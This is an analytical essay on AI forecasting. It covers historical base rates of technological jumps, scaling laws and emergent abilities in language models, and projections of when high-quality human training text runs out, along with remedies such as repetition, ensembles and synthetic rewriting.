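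Bridges fit the definition of a step better. The longest span grew by about 12 feet a year between 1826 and 1929. The George Washington Bridge then almost doubled the record. ASCE's *George Washington Bridge* calls its design a departure for suspension bridges. The Golden Gate Bridge added another 700 feet in 1937. From then until 1981 the record grew by about 10 feet a year, close to the old rate but from a much higher level. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* records the next jump in 1998, when the Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge was 56 years ahead of its trend.

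The Great Eastern is closer to a pull-forward. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for another forty years.

Progress in superconductors sped up and later stopped. After 1986 the record for the highest temperature at which a material superconducts rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, fourteen times the old rate, and it passed 130 kelvin in 1993. The record for materials at ordinary pressure then stood for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. A forecast of continued fast progress made in 1988 would have held for only about five years. This is the historical case most like the argument that a jump in AI uses up a finite stock. However, the stock in this case was the easy improvements to one family of materials, which nobody could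 have measured in advance.

### A different estimate of the base rate

AI Impacts searched for jumps, so we can't use its figures to estimate how often an ordinary technology has one. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big.

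That gives 12 in 50, or 24%. Sempere guessed that only a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large and robust jump, which lowers the estimate to 4 in 50, or 8%. He measured the time to each technology's first big jump from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average was 88 years, so a technology that will have a big jump at some point has roughly a 1% chance of one each year. If you don't know whether it will, the chance is about 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' average for large and robust jumps.

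Both sets of figures involve a lot of judgement, so their agreement is weak evidence. AI Impacts had already measured eight of Sempere's technologies and found jumps in only three, while Sempere thought a big jump plausible in seven of the eight. His 1% also applies only to the wait for a first big jump, so it can't be used to tell whether a second comes sooner.

### Problems with the evidence

The most obvious problem is that people suggested these cases because they looked abrupt. AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends, but says this is at best an upper limit for technology in general. This selection probably affects the repeat counts less than the 32% figure, because one famous invention is enough to get a trend onto the list, whatever happened afterwards. It still affects them, because someone searching for abrupt trends will notice those with several jumps first.

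Researchers can also pick the measure after the fact. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* shows that the Eiffel Tower was almost 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time. Nuclear weapons were a 7,000-year jump in energy per weight, but may not have been any cheaper per unit of explosive power. Among the 38 measures studied, the 16 that tracked a single product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The three measures meant to capture overall value had no jumps, though overall value was also the hardest to measure.

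The choice of curve matters just as much. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) found that all of the Royal Navy's jumps disappear if you fit a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. The Great Eastern's jump shrinks from 400 years of progress to 11 or 13. But that curve would have been a poor way to forecast, because it rises to infinitely large ships in the late 1860s.

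Some jumps also owe more to spending than to technique. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The Paris gun may have been feasible for years before Germany wanted a weapon to frighten Parisians. The Great Eastern seems to have been built mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea, although Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* adds that he built it just as shipbuilders were moving from wood to metal. When money causes a jump, the next one depends on whether someone will multiply the budget again.

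A more sweeping objection is that the exercise is useless because, with enough hindsight, one can always find some measure on which an invention looks smooth. On this view, physics was a better guide to nuclear weapons than the history of explosives, because the masses of atoms already implied how much energy fission would release. That is true of nuclear weapons, but nobody has a comparable theory for predicting how large the next jump in AI could be, so a rough base rate is better than nothing.

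### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Neither of the two AI trends in the collection jumped. AlexNet, the 2012 program often credited with starting the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, which was two years long. Chess ratings rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph.

The AI jumps now in dispute amount to months of progress, far below the ten-year minimum. It might be fairer to measure a jump against the length of its trend, since AI moves faster than shipbuilding. The 1987 superconductor was 140 years ahead on a 75-year trend, or 187%. The Fairey Delta 2 was 19 years ahead on 52 years of records, or 37%. The steamship Oregon, which beat the Atlantic record in 1884, was 10 years ahead on 43 years of records, or 23%, and the researchers thought that might be noise.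 A model five months ahead of a three-year trend would score 14%, so it would not look like a clear break even on this scale.

Intense competition also seems to make progress smoother. From 1841 to 1909, shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner across the Atlantic, and the record mostly rose in small steps. The larger jumps came later, when fewer people were trying to break it. AI Impacts treats this as weak evidence that jumps happen in measures that get little attention. Overall AI capability gets far more attention than a narrow skill that developers have only just begun to train, so repeated jumps are more plausible in that kind of skill than on a broad index such as ECI.

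Sempere adjusted his estimate for AI to a 30% chance that it ever has a large and robust jump and, if it does, a chance of about 2% a year. He admitted that he had no principled way to make this adjustment, and that the numbers might apply only while humans do the research. The second caveat matters because a longer bridge doesn't help anyone design the next one, and the 38 trends can't show how often jumps repeat when a technology strongly speeds up its own development.

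## Did scaling ever bring increasing returns?

The argument that AI has used up a stock of good data starts from the claim that each past increase in model size and training added more ability than the one before. We can test this claim with language models, though not with the history of bridges and ships, because researchers have trained hundreds of language models at different sizes and recorded how much the extra data and computing power improved them.

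### What more data does to the loss

Researchers at DeepMind fitted the best-known scaling law in 2022 and used it to design a model they named Chinchilla. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and described the results with this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict exactly which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, while the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

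The constants that DeepMind published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots on a graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. DeepMind had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to shift the data part of a typical prediction by about 13%. The corrected formula is:

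L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

At 1 trillion tokens, the data part of the loss is 0.085. Doubling the data to 2 trillion reduces it to 0.066, a drop of 0.019. At 15 trillion tokens it is 0.032, and doubling to 30 trillion lowers it by only 0.007. The first doubling raises the probability that the model typically gives to the right next token by about 1.9% of its earlier value, and the second by about 0.7%. The second doubling also takes fifteen times as much new text, so each extra trillion tokens lowers the loss by only about one-fortieth as much.

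The same pattern holds from any starting point. Each doubling of the data removes 22% of the remaining data part of the loss, so it reduces the loss by 78% as much as the previous doubling while requiring twice as much new text. Model size works the same way. Any formula of this shape with positive exponents has diminishing returns at every scale, including the scales reached in the years when progress felt fastest.

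The exact figures are less certain. DeepMind's runs used at most 500 billion tokens, so both examples are extrapolations, and the standard error of B is more than half its value. With the original constants, the falls would be 0.028 and 0.013. *Skaling* (2026) tests a newer formula that, on one collection of training runs, more than halved the error in predicting the effect of larger datasets. The practical advice has held up better. The corrected formula gives a recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which DeepMind used for Chinchilla, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that this recommendation holds under various changes to the analysis.

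### Why the data exponent is small

For years, researchers knew the exponents only from experiments. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the data exponent from two properties of the text itself. Their central idea is that a model trained on more text can use words further back to predict the next one.

Suppose a model predicts the next token from the previous *n* tokens. A longer context leaves less uncertainty, and the part that context can still remove shrinks roughly as 1/n^u. But the statistical link between two tokens also weakens with the distance between them, roughly as 1/n^v. A model trained on D tokens can't pick out links weaker than the random noise in its sample, which is about 1/√D. The furthest useful token is the one where link and noise are equal:

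1/n^v = 1/√D, which gives n = D^(1/(2v))

With that *n*, the removable uncertainty shrinks as 1/D^(u/(2v)). So the data exponent should be:

b = u/(2v)

The researchers measured *u* and *v* separately and did not adjust them to match the final result. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, *u* is 0.325 and *v* is 0.88, so *b* should be about 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, *u* is 0.265 and *v* is 0.94, so *b* should be about 0.141. Models trained from scratch on each collection improved at close to the predicted rates.

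Those exponents imply that, on TinyStories, a model needs about 3.4 times as much text to use context from twice as far back, and about 42 times as much to halve its removable loss. On the Wikipedia articles, halving the removable loss takes about 136 times as much text.

If the theory is right, diminishing returns to data come largely from the structure of language, and ordinary engineering improvements won't remove them. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures share the same exponent and differ only in a constant multiplier. They don't rule out an undiscovered architecture or learning method with a larger exponent. In a toy language with a simple hierarchy, convolutional networks (a design from image recognition) already learn from less data than transformers, the standard design for language models.

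Tests have supported the theory only at small scale. The models in those tests learned to use a few tens of tokens of context, while the largest commercial models accept more than 100,000 and train on trillions. The theory's exponents are at most about half the corrected Chinchilla figure. Because the text and the range of sizes were different, the theory neither contradicts nor confirms that figure.

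### How small gains add up over a long task

People want models to finish jobs, not just to reach a lower loss, and a job may need 50 steps to go right in a row. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can't repair a mistake, its chance of finishing 50 steps is *p*^50. At 90% accuracy per step, that chance is about 0.5%. At 95% it is 8%, and at 99% it is 61%. The four-point improvement from 95% to 99% therefore helps much more than the five-point improvement before it, and turns a system that usually fails into a useful one.

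Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the sum around and ask how long a task a model can finish half the time:

length = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

That gives about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles that number, so each doubling needs a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before. A measure like METR's time horizon can therefore keep doubling while accuracy on each step barely seems to rise.

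Whether these are increasing returns depends on how much computing power each gain requires. The next table assumes that each doubling of computing power cuts a model's errors per step by a fifth. That rate is invented, though close to the 22% by which doubling the data shrinks the data part of the loss. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Computing power | Errors per step | Success on 50 steps | Gain from the latest doubling | Gain per extra unit of power |
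|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | – | – |
| 2 | 8% | 1.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 3.7% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 5.1% | 7.2% | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 4.1% | 12.4% | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| 32 | 3.3% | 18.9% | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 2.6% | 26.5% | 7.6 | 0.2 |
| 128 | 2.1% | 34.7% | 8.2 | 0.13 |
| 256 | 1.7% | 42.9% | 8.3 | 0.06 |
| 512 | 1.3% | 50.9% | 8.0 | 0.03 |

Each of the first eight doublings of computing power brings a bigger gain than the last. But each doubling also adds twice as much computing power as the one before, and the gain per unit hardly rises before it starts to fall at the third doubling. A developer who keeps doubling will therefore see progress on this task accelerate long after the returns per unit of computing power have begun to diminish.

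Real models don't make independent errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

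The researchers then planted false totals in the record of earlier turns, and the models made more mistakes of their own. Larger models sustained the task for longer but still showed this effect, while models that reasoned at length before answering did not. The simple formula therefore overestimates the performance of models whose mistakes lead to more mistakes, and underestimates that of models that notice and correct them.

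### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Much of the belief in increasing returns comes from the early GPT models. GPT-2 (2019) wrote fluent passages and could sometimes do a task if a user phrased it as text to continue. GPT-3 (2020), a larger version of the same model, was much better at this. Users could put a few worked examples before a question, and the model would often follow the pattern without further training. This made GPT-3 seem like a different kind of system, not just a larger one.

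Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which performance stayed near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. GPT-3 models started to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, but needed 175 billion for four- or five-digit numbers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing.

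One of their cases seems to support the expectation of another jump. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it even at full size, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the reason. Google's PaLM later passed with a similar design and 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues concluded that tasks beyond current models were prime candidates for future emergence.

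They also reported evidence that performance doesn't depend on size alone. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. Better training data is one possible reason. The ability to follow written instructions first appeared at 68 billion parameters, and other researchers soon produced similar behaviour in a model with 11 billion. A size threshold may just reflect how inefficiently the first successful method used computing power.

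The main reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), argued that the jump often comes from how answers are scored. Suppose a five-digit answer counts only if all five digits are right. As in the fifty-step calculation, the probabilities multiply, so a model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%, and one that gets each right 90% of the time will score 59%. The chance of getting a digit right may have risen smoothly all along.

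"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. On arithmetic problems given to the GPT-3 family, the sudden improvement became gradual when the score counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer. Under the strict score, asking many more questions showed that the small models were above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first.

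This explains many of the apparent jumps, but they can still matter. A bank that uses a model to add up accounts needs the correct total, and a total with four of its five digits right is of little use. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a smoother measure often gives warning of the jump, but not that the model's usefulness changed gradually.

### What researchers have found since

Some thresholds remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same text and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they reached it through more parameters or more data. On eight of twelve tests, performance rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, all exams or mathematics problems, performance was no better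 than guessing until loss dropped to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues still found the exam thresholds when they measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer, which should have smoothed the thresholds away if they were an artefact of scoring. The Brier score, another smooth measure, gave less clear evidence because it began to improve before the threshold. Improvement after the threshold was gradual, so the curve bends there rather than jumping.

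Luck also affects whether a model gains an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. At some sizes, most models either learned to add numbers longer than any in training or clearly failed to, with few in between. As size increased, the chance that a model would succeed rose fairly smoothly.

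The same split appeared in a real language model. Researchers reset part of a model with half a billion parameters in 80 random ways and retrained each copy on data that was 10% exam questions. Some copies relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, while others failed almost completely. With a model three times as large, every copy succeeded. A company normally trains its largest model only once, so outsiders see one result at each size, and a gradual rise in the chance of success can look like a sudden jump in capability.

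Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside small models. An attention head is a part of the model that selects which earlier tokens to use. On a simple copying task, the probability of the right answer stayed tiny for much of training, then rose sharply just as several heads learned to select the right tokens. When they transplanted the attention patterns of 16 heads into a slightly earlier version of the same model, most of the ability appeared early. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and more reliably. These models had at most 410 million parameters, so the finding may not carry over to complicated skills in much larger ones.

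So at least some jumps in single skills are real, and they seem to be common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, results were noisy or flat, got worse with scale, changed direction or improved suddenly. On the scoring dispute, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly finds that choosing the measure carefully removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

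None of this amounts to increasing returns in general. When a skill appears suddenly, the increase in model size that produced it has a very large return, but the next increase improves that skill little. Because skills appear at different sizes, the average over hundreds of them can still rise smoothly.

### A straight line on a logarithmic chart

AI companies often show charts on which performance rises in a straight line as computing power grows. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computing power. When OpenAI presented its reasoning model o1 in 2024, accuracy on a mathematics contest rose in a fairly straight line on such a chart. Equal gains in accuracy therefore needed exponentially more computing power, which computer scientists usually take as a sign of brute force.

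Ord makes the same complaint about OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, in which loss is proportional to computing power raised to the −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took around 70 times the computing power of the model before. In most fields, people would expect at least a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed, but according to Ord they divide it by a constant and don't change the exponent.

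The million-fold figure makes scaling look worse than it is, because it treats all loss as removable. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, most of the loss is in E, the term that more computation cannot reduce. If developers divide computation sensibly between model size and data, the removable loss falls as computation to about the −0.18 power. Returns still diminish, but halving the removable loss takes roughly 50 times as much computation rather than a million times. On this measure, each 70-fold leap cut the removable loss by slightly more than half.

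A better reply is that value may rise faster than accuracy, as Ord accepts. A model that can finish a day's work may be worth far more than eight times as much as one that can finish an hour's, because nobody has to supervise the handovers between hour-long tasks. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that a model's economic value may lie in the length of the tasks it can complete.

In the table, each doubling of computing power lengthens the tasks a model can finish by about a quarter. For value to double too, it would have to grow roughly as the cube of task length, so a task twice as long would be worth eight times as much. That could happen near a threshold, such as the point where a customer can stop checking the work, but it seems unlikely as a general rule.

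But companies have reason to keep spending as long as the next model is worth more than it costs, even if returns aren't increasing. In 2020 the largest training runs were cheap compared with what a big company could afford, and the possible payoff was the value of a large share of all human labour. Investors could rationally fund scaling for years despite diminishing returns, so the fast progress that followed doesn't prove that returns were rising.

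### Increasing on which scale?

More data won't settle whether returns were increasing, because the shape of the curve depends on the units of the vertical axis. For the same models in the table, the error rate falls by less with each doubling, while the success rate at first rises by more.

Gregory Lewis disputes that equal steps on the ECI mean equal gains in capability, and he raises the same problem for time horizons. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to minutes, that single update added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. On a logarithmic scale, it added about 1.3 doublings, which is impressive but not absurd. Lewis also notes that with each doubling of the horizon, the share of METR's tasks solved rises by about 6 percentage points. One can therefore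 plot nearly the same results as an explosive curve or as a fairly straight line.

He suspects that much of the exponential trend comes from measuring tasks by how long they take people. That time may grow exponentially as tasks get harder, and steady progress in difficulty would then appear as repeated doubling in hours. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that could settle which scale is natural, the way thermodynamics eventually did for temperature.

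Even loss, which has exact units, depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues found cases in which switching to a different sample of text changed which training data appeared better. A developer who improves the training data can therefore make a model more capable in ways that the measured loss doesn't reflect.

One can still measure returns in something people care about for its own sake, such as bugs fixed or hours of paid work saved. Those units mean the same thing at both ends of the scale. But the answer applies only to the unit chosen, and returns may increase in bugs fixed but not in hours saved.

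### What is left of the premise

Premise 1 is false for loss, and for most tasks it is probably false per dollar. It is most plausible when "each enlargement" means each *multiplication* of computing power, and when the ability requires getting many steps right or depends on a skill that appears suddenly. In those cases, a doubling can bring a larger gain than the one before, until success becomes common and the gains level off.

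This narrower version doesn't support the rest of the argument about data very well. If small reductions in loss can produce large gains in ability, then a shortage of text that still allows small reductions might not prevent another jump. In the 50-step example, raising accuracy per step from 95% to 99% raised the success rate from 8% to 61%. Another jump depends on whether developers can still gain those last few points of accuracy, and whether they need more human text to do it.

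## Is good human text running out, and how much does that matter?

The argument about stocks also assumes that good human text is running out, and researchers can check this by counting, at least roughly.

### How much text is there?

The best-known estimate of how much text is available is in *Will we run out of data?*, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published for Epoch AI in 2022 and revised in 2024. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published median is higher, at 510 trillion, because the researchers combined ranges instead of single numbers. Their 95% range is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

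Developers wouldn't want most of this text. The researchers judged from experiments with filtered web text that between 10% and 40% is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed. They then multiplied what was left by three to five, because a model can usefully train on the same page several times. This gives an "effective" stock of about 400 trillion tokens, which corresponds to only about 100 trillion tokens of good, distinct text.

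The forecast also depends on how fast training sets grow. They grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year between 2010 and 2024, when the largest had around 10 trillion tokens (Meta's Llama 3 had 15 trillion). Four more years at that pace would bring the largest to about 330 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a second projection based on computing power, and expected training sets to match the stock of human text in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. The date comes about a year earlier if developers use more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio, as many do to build smaller models that are cheaper to run.

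We are now in the first year of that range, but outsiders can't tell how close the leading companies are to running out of text, because those companies rarely publish the size of their training sets. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them generated by older Qwen models, compared with the 24 trillion expected from the trend.

The date when human text runs out depends little on the size of the stock. If use grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock twice as large lasts only nine or ten months longer. Private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook might raise the total to 3,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would delay the date by a year and a half, and call using such text a grave violation of users' privacy. Hiring writers would not help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about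 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### The "data wall" reports of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources, and both cited a shortage of fresh, high-quality text as one reason. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

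In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." He compared data to fossil fuel and predicted the end of pretraining as people knew it.

These accounts are weak evidence that a shortage of text caused the disappointing results. Ordinary diminishing returns could also explain them, and the companies published no experiment that could distinguish the two explanations. By Epoch AI's count, developers in 2024 had used only about a tenth of the good text on the web, though they may well have used up most of the best.

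Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) takes the more moderate view that scarce web data made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. Nobody can observe how fast progress would have been with more text, but this view fits the diminishing returns in the Chinchilla formula.

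### What repetition buys

The simplest response to a shortage is to show the model the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what this is worth. Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

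U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* is a fitted constant, about 15.4, that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. While R is small, the total is close to U × (1 + R), so a repeated token counts for almost as much as a new one. As R grows, the exponential term approaches zero and the total levels off at U × (1 + R*).

Four passes over 10 trillion distinct tokens (three repeats) are worth about as much as 37 trillion fresh tokens. Ten passes are worth about 78 trillion, forty are worth about 152 trillion, and no number of passes is worth more than about 164 trillion. Each pass takes the same computing power, but the fourth adds the equivalent of 8.5 trillion fresh tokens and the fortieth adds 0.8 trillion.

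Muennighoff and colleagues found that an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. They also found that they could replace up to half of the English text with code without hurting performance on English tasks. They estimate that a developer could double a text dataset by adding code, make four passes over the result, and do about as well as with eight times as much text.

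However, the formula assumes that extra passes never do harm. In practice a model can *overfit*, memorising its training text at the expense of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this but left most such runs out of the fit because they expected better training settings to prevent it.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm into the formula. They trained hundreds of models with between 15 million and 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes. Their simplest version treats repeated tokens as fresh and then adds a penalty to the predicted loss:

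penalty = P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant and N is the number of parameters. More repeats and larger models increase the penalty, while more distinct text reduces it. For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing power, the 2023 formula predicts that the best model has 950 million parameters and trains for seven passes, while the most detailed version of the new formula predicts 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one reached a lower loss, about 2.88 compared with 2.96.

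Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by comparing models trained on it with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes.

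In the 2023 formula, the average repeat falls to half the value of a fresh token after about 25 passes. Five passes over 10 trillion tokens are worth 45 trillion fresh tokens under that formula, but only 30 trillion if the average repeat is already worth half a fresh token by then. Part of the gap probably comes from the training settings, since Chai and Xiong used none of the usual protections against overfitting. Their largest model had 2 billion parameters.

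They also explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. When the text was fixed at a billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion parameters did best after fewer than four. When the amount of text grew along with the model, the best number of passes over web text stayed near four. Frontier developers are heading for the first situation, with growing models and a fixed supply of web text. Models also tolerated less repetition of code than of prose. Twelve passes over code gave worse results than one, while twelve passes over web text still gave better results than one.

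### Spending computing power instead of text

Repeating text uses extra computing power to make up for missing data, and there are better ways to do this. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model one could build from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing power. With the usual approach, adding parameters or passes over the text eventually raised the loss, and the lowest loss reached was 3.75.

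Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and so makes memorising harder. The best value for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. (Lovelace and colleagues found that a tenfold increase removed about 70% of the overfitting penalty.) With stronger weight decay, bigger models kept improving, towards a predicted limit of 3.43. The second remedy was an ensemble, which means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Together, the two remedies lowered the predicted limit to 3.17.

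The usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match that limit, but the limit assumes an infinite number of infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and the usual approach would need 3.75 times as much text to match it. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but the researchers also trained a single small model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

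The method uses an enormous amount of computing power. Each of those five models had seven parameters for every token, whereas Chinchilla had one parameter for every twenty tokens. At seven parameters per token, training on 100 trillion tokens would need models with 700 trillion parameters each. Kim and colleagues tested the method on up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that the saving in text will persist with more tokens. Even if they are right, frontier developers would run short of computing power long before they could get the full saving.

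The method looks more practical for specialised text. Kim and colleagues further trained eight copies of an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion tokens.

Diffusion language models briefly seemed to offer something better still. Training hides some tokens at random and the model learns to fill them in, so the task changes with every pass over a text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, found that these models need two to five times as much text as ordinary (autoregressive) ones in a single pass, but tolerate far more repetition. Their fitted formula predicts that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion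 tokens before getting worse, but this extrapolates very far from the training runs used to fit it. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) adapted the 2023 repetition formula to compare the two kinds of model and found that diffusion models do better when data is limited.

Much of that advantage came from training the ordinary models with too little weight decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48, which is roughly a tie because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound on the true loss. Hiding tokens during training still helped ordinary models a little, which Xu and colleagues estimate was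 equivalent to having 1.3 times as much text.

### Text that models rewrite

Developers can also have a model rewrite each page, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, and train on both the originals and the rewrites. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, fitted a scaling law that accounts for the share of rewritten text and the computing power used for rewriting.

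They first studied a case with plenty of fresh text. The best share of rewritten text in the training data rose from under 10% in small runs to 32% in a run more than 3,000 times as large, which produced a model with 22 billion parameters. That model's error on a broad collection of text was 0.983 bits per byte (a measure like loss, where lower is better), compared with 1.061 for a model trained only on original text. On 10 of 16 sources, it also predicted text better than the model that had done the rewriting, with about a tenth as much training computation.

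But this doesn't show that rewriting stretches a limited supply of text. The rewriting model had trained on 11 trillion tokens, including better code and mathematics than the new model's web text contained. Some of the gain probably came from that extra material.

The second experiment, by Roberts and colleagues, is a fairer test. They used only 5 billion tokens and trained the rewriting model on the same tokens. It was the same size as the final model, and they gave it only 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model as examples. Without rewrites, a model with 3 billion parameters got worse after about three passes through the data. The best mixture of originals and rewrites beat the originals alone at every training budget they tried, and the share of rewrites in that mixture rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. Since the rewriting model had learned very little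 from outside the 5 billion tokens, most of the gain must have come from better use of the same information.

On question answering, training on the originals alone worked better until the budget exceeded six passes' worth of computing power. Researchers also disagree about whether paraphrasing helps larger models. Roberts and colleagues report that *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which fits one law to repeated and paraphrased text, projects that paraphrasing will stop helping beyond 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues' own 22-billion-parameter model is a counterexample, but the result applies only to developers who still have plenty of fresh text.

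Machine-written text is plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024. But models trained repeatedly on machine output may lose the variety of human writing. Kim and colleagues avoided this in a test where one model learned from another of the same size. They mixed in the original text, and the second model ended up better than the first.

### Three kinds of shortage

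Almost all of these experiments address only one kind of shortage. Forethought distinguishes a shortage of *quantity*, where developers need more of the same sort of text, from a shortage of *quality*, where they need better demonstrations of the same skills, and a shortage of *coverage*, where the data doesn't show a skill at all. Its example of the last is a finished financial spreadsheet, which doesn't show the steps an expert took to build it.

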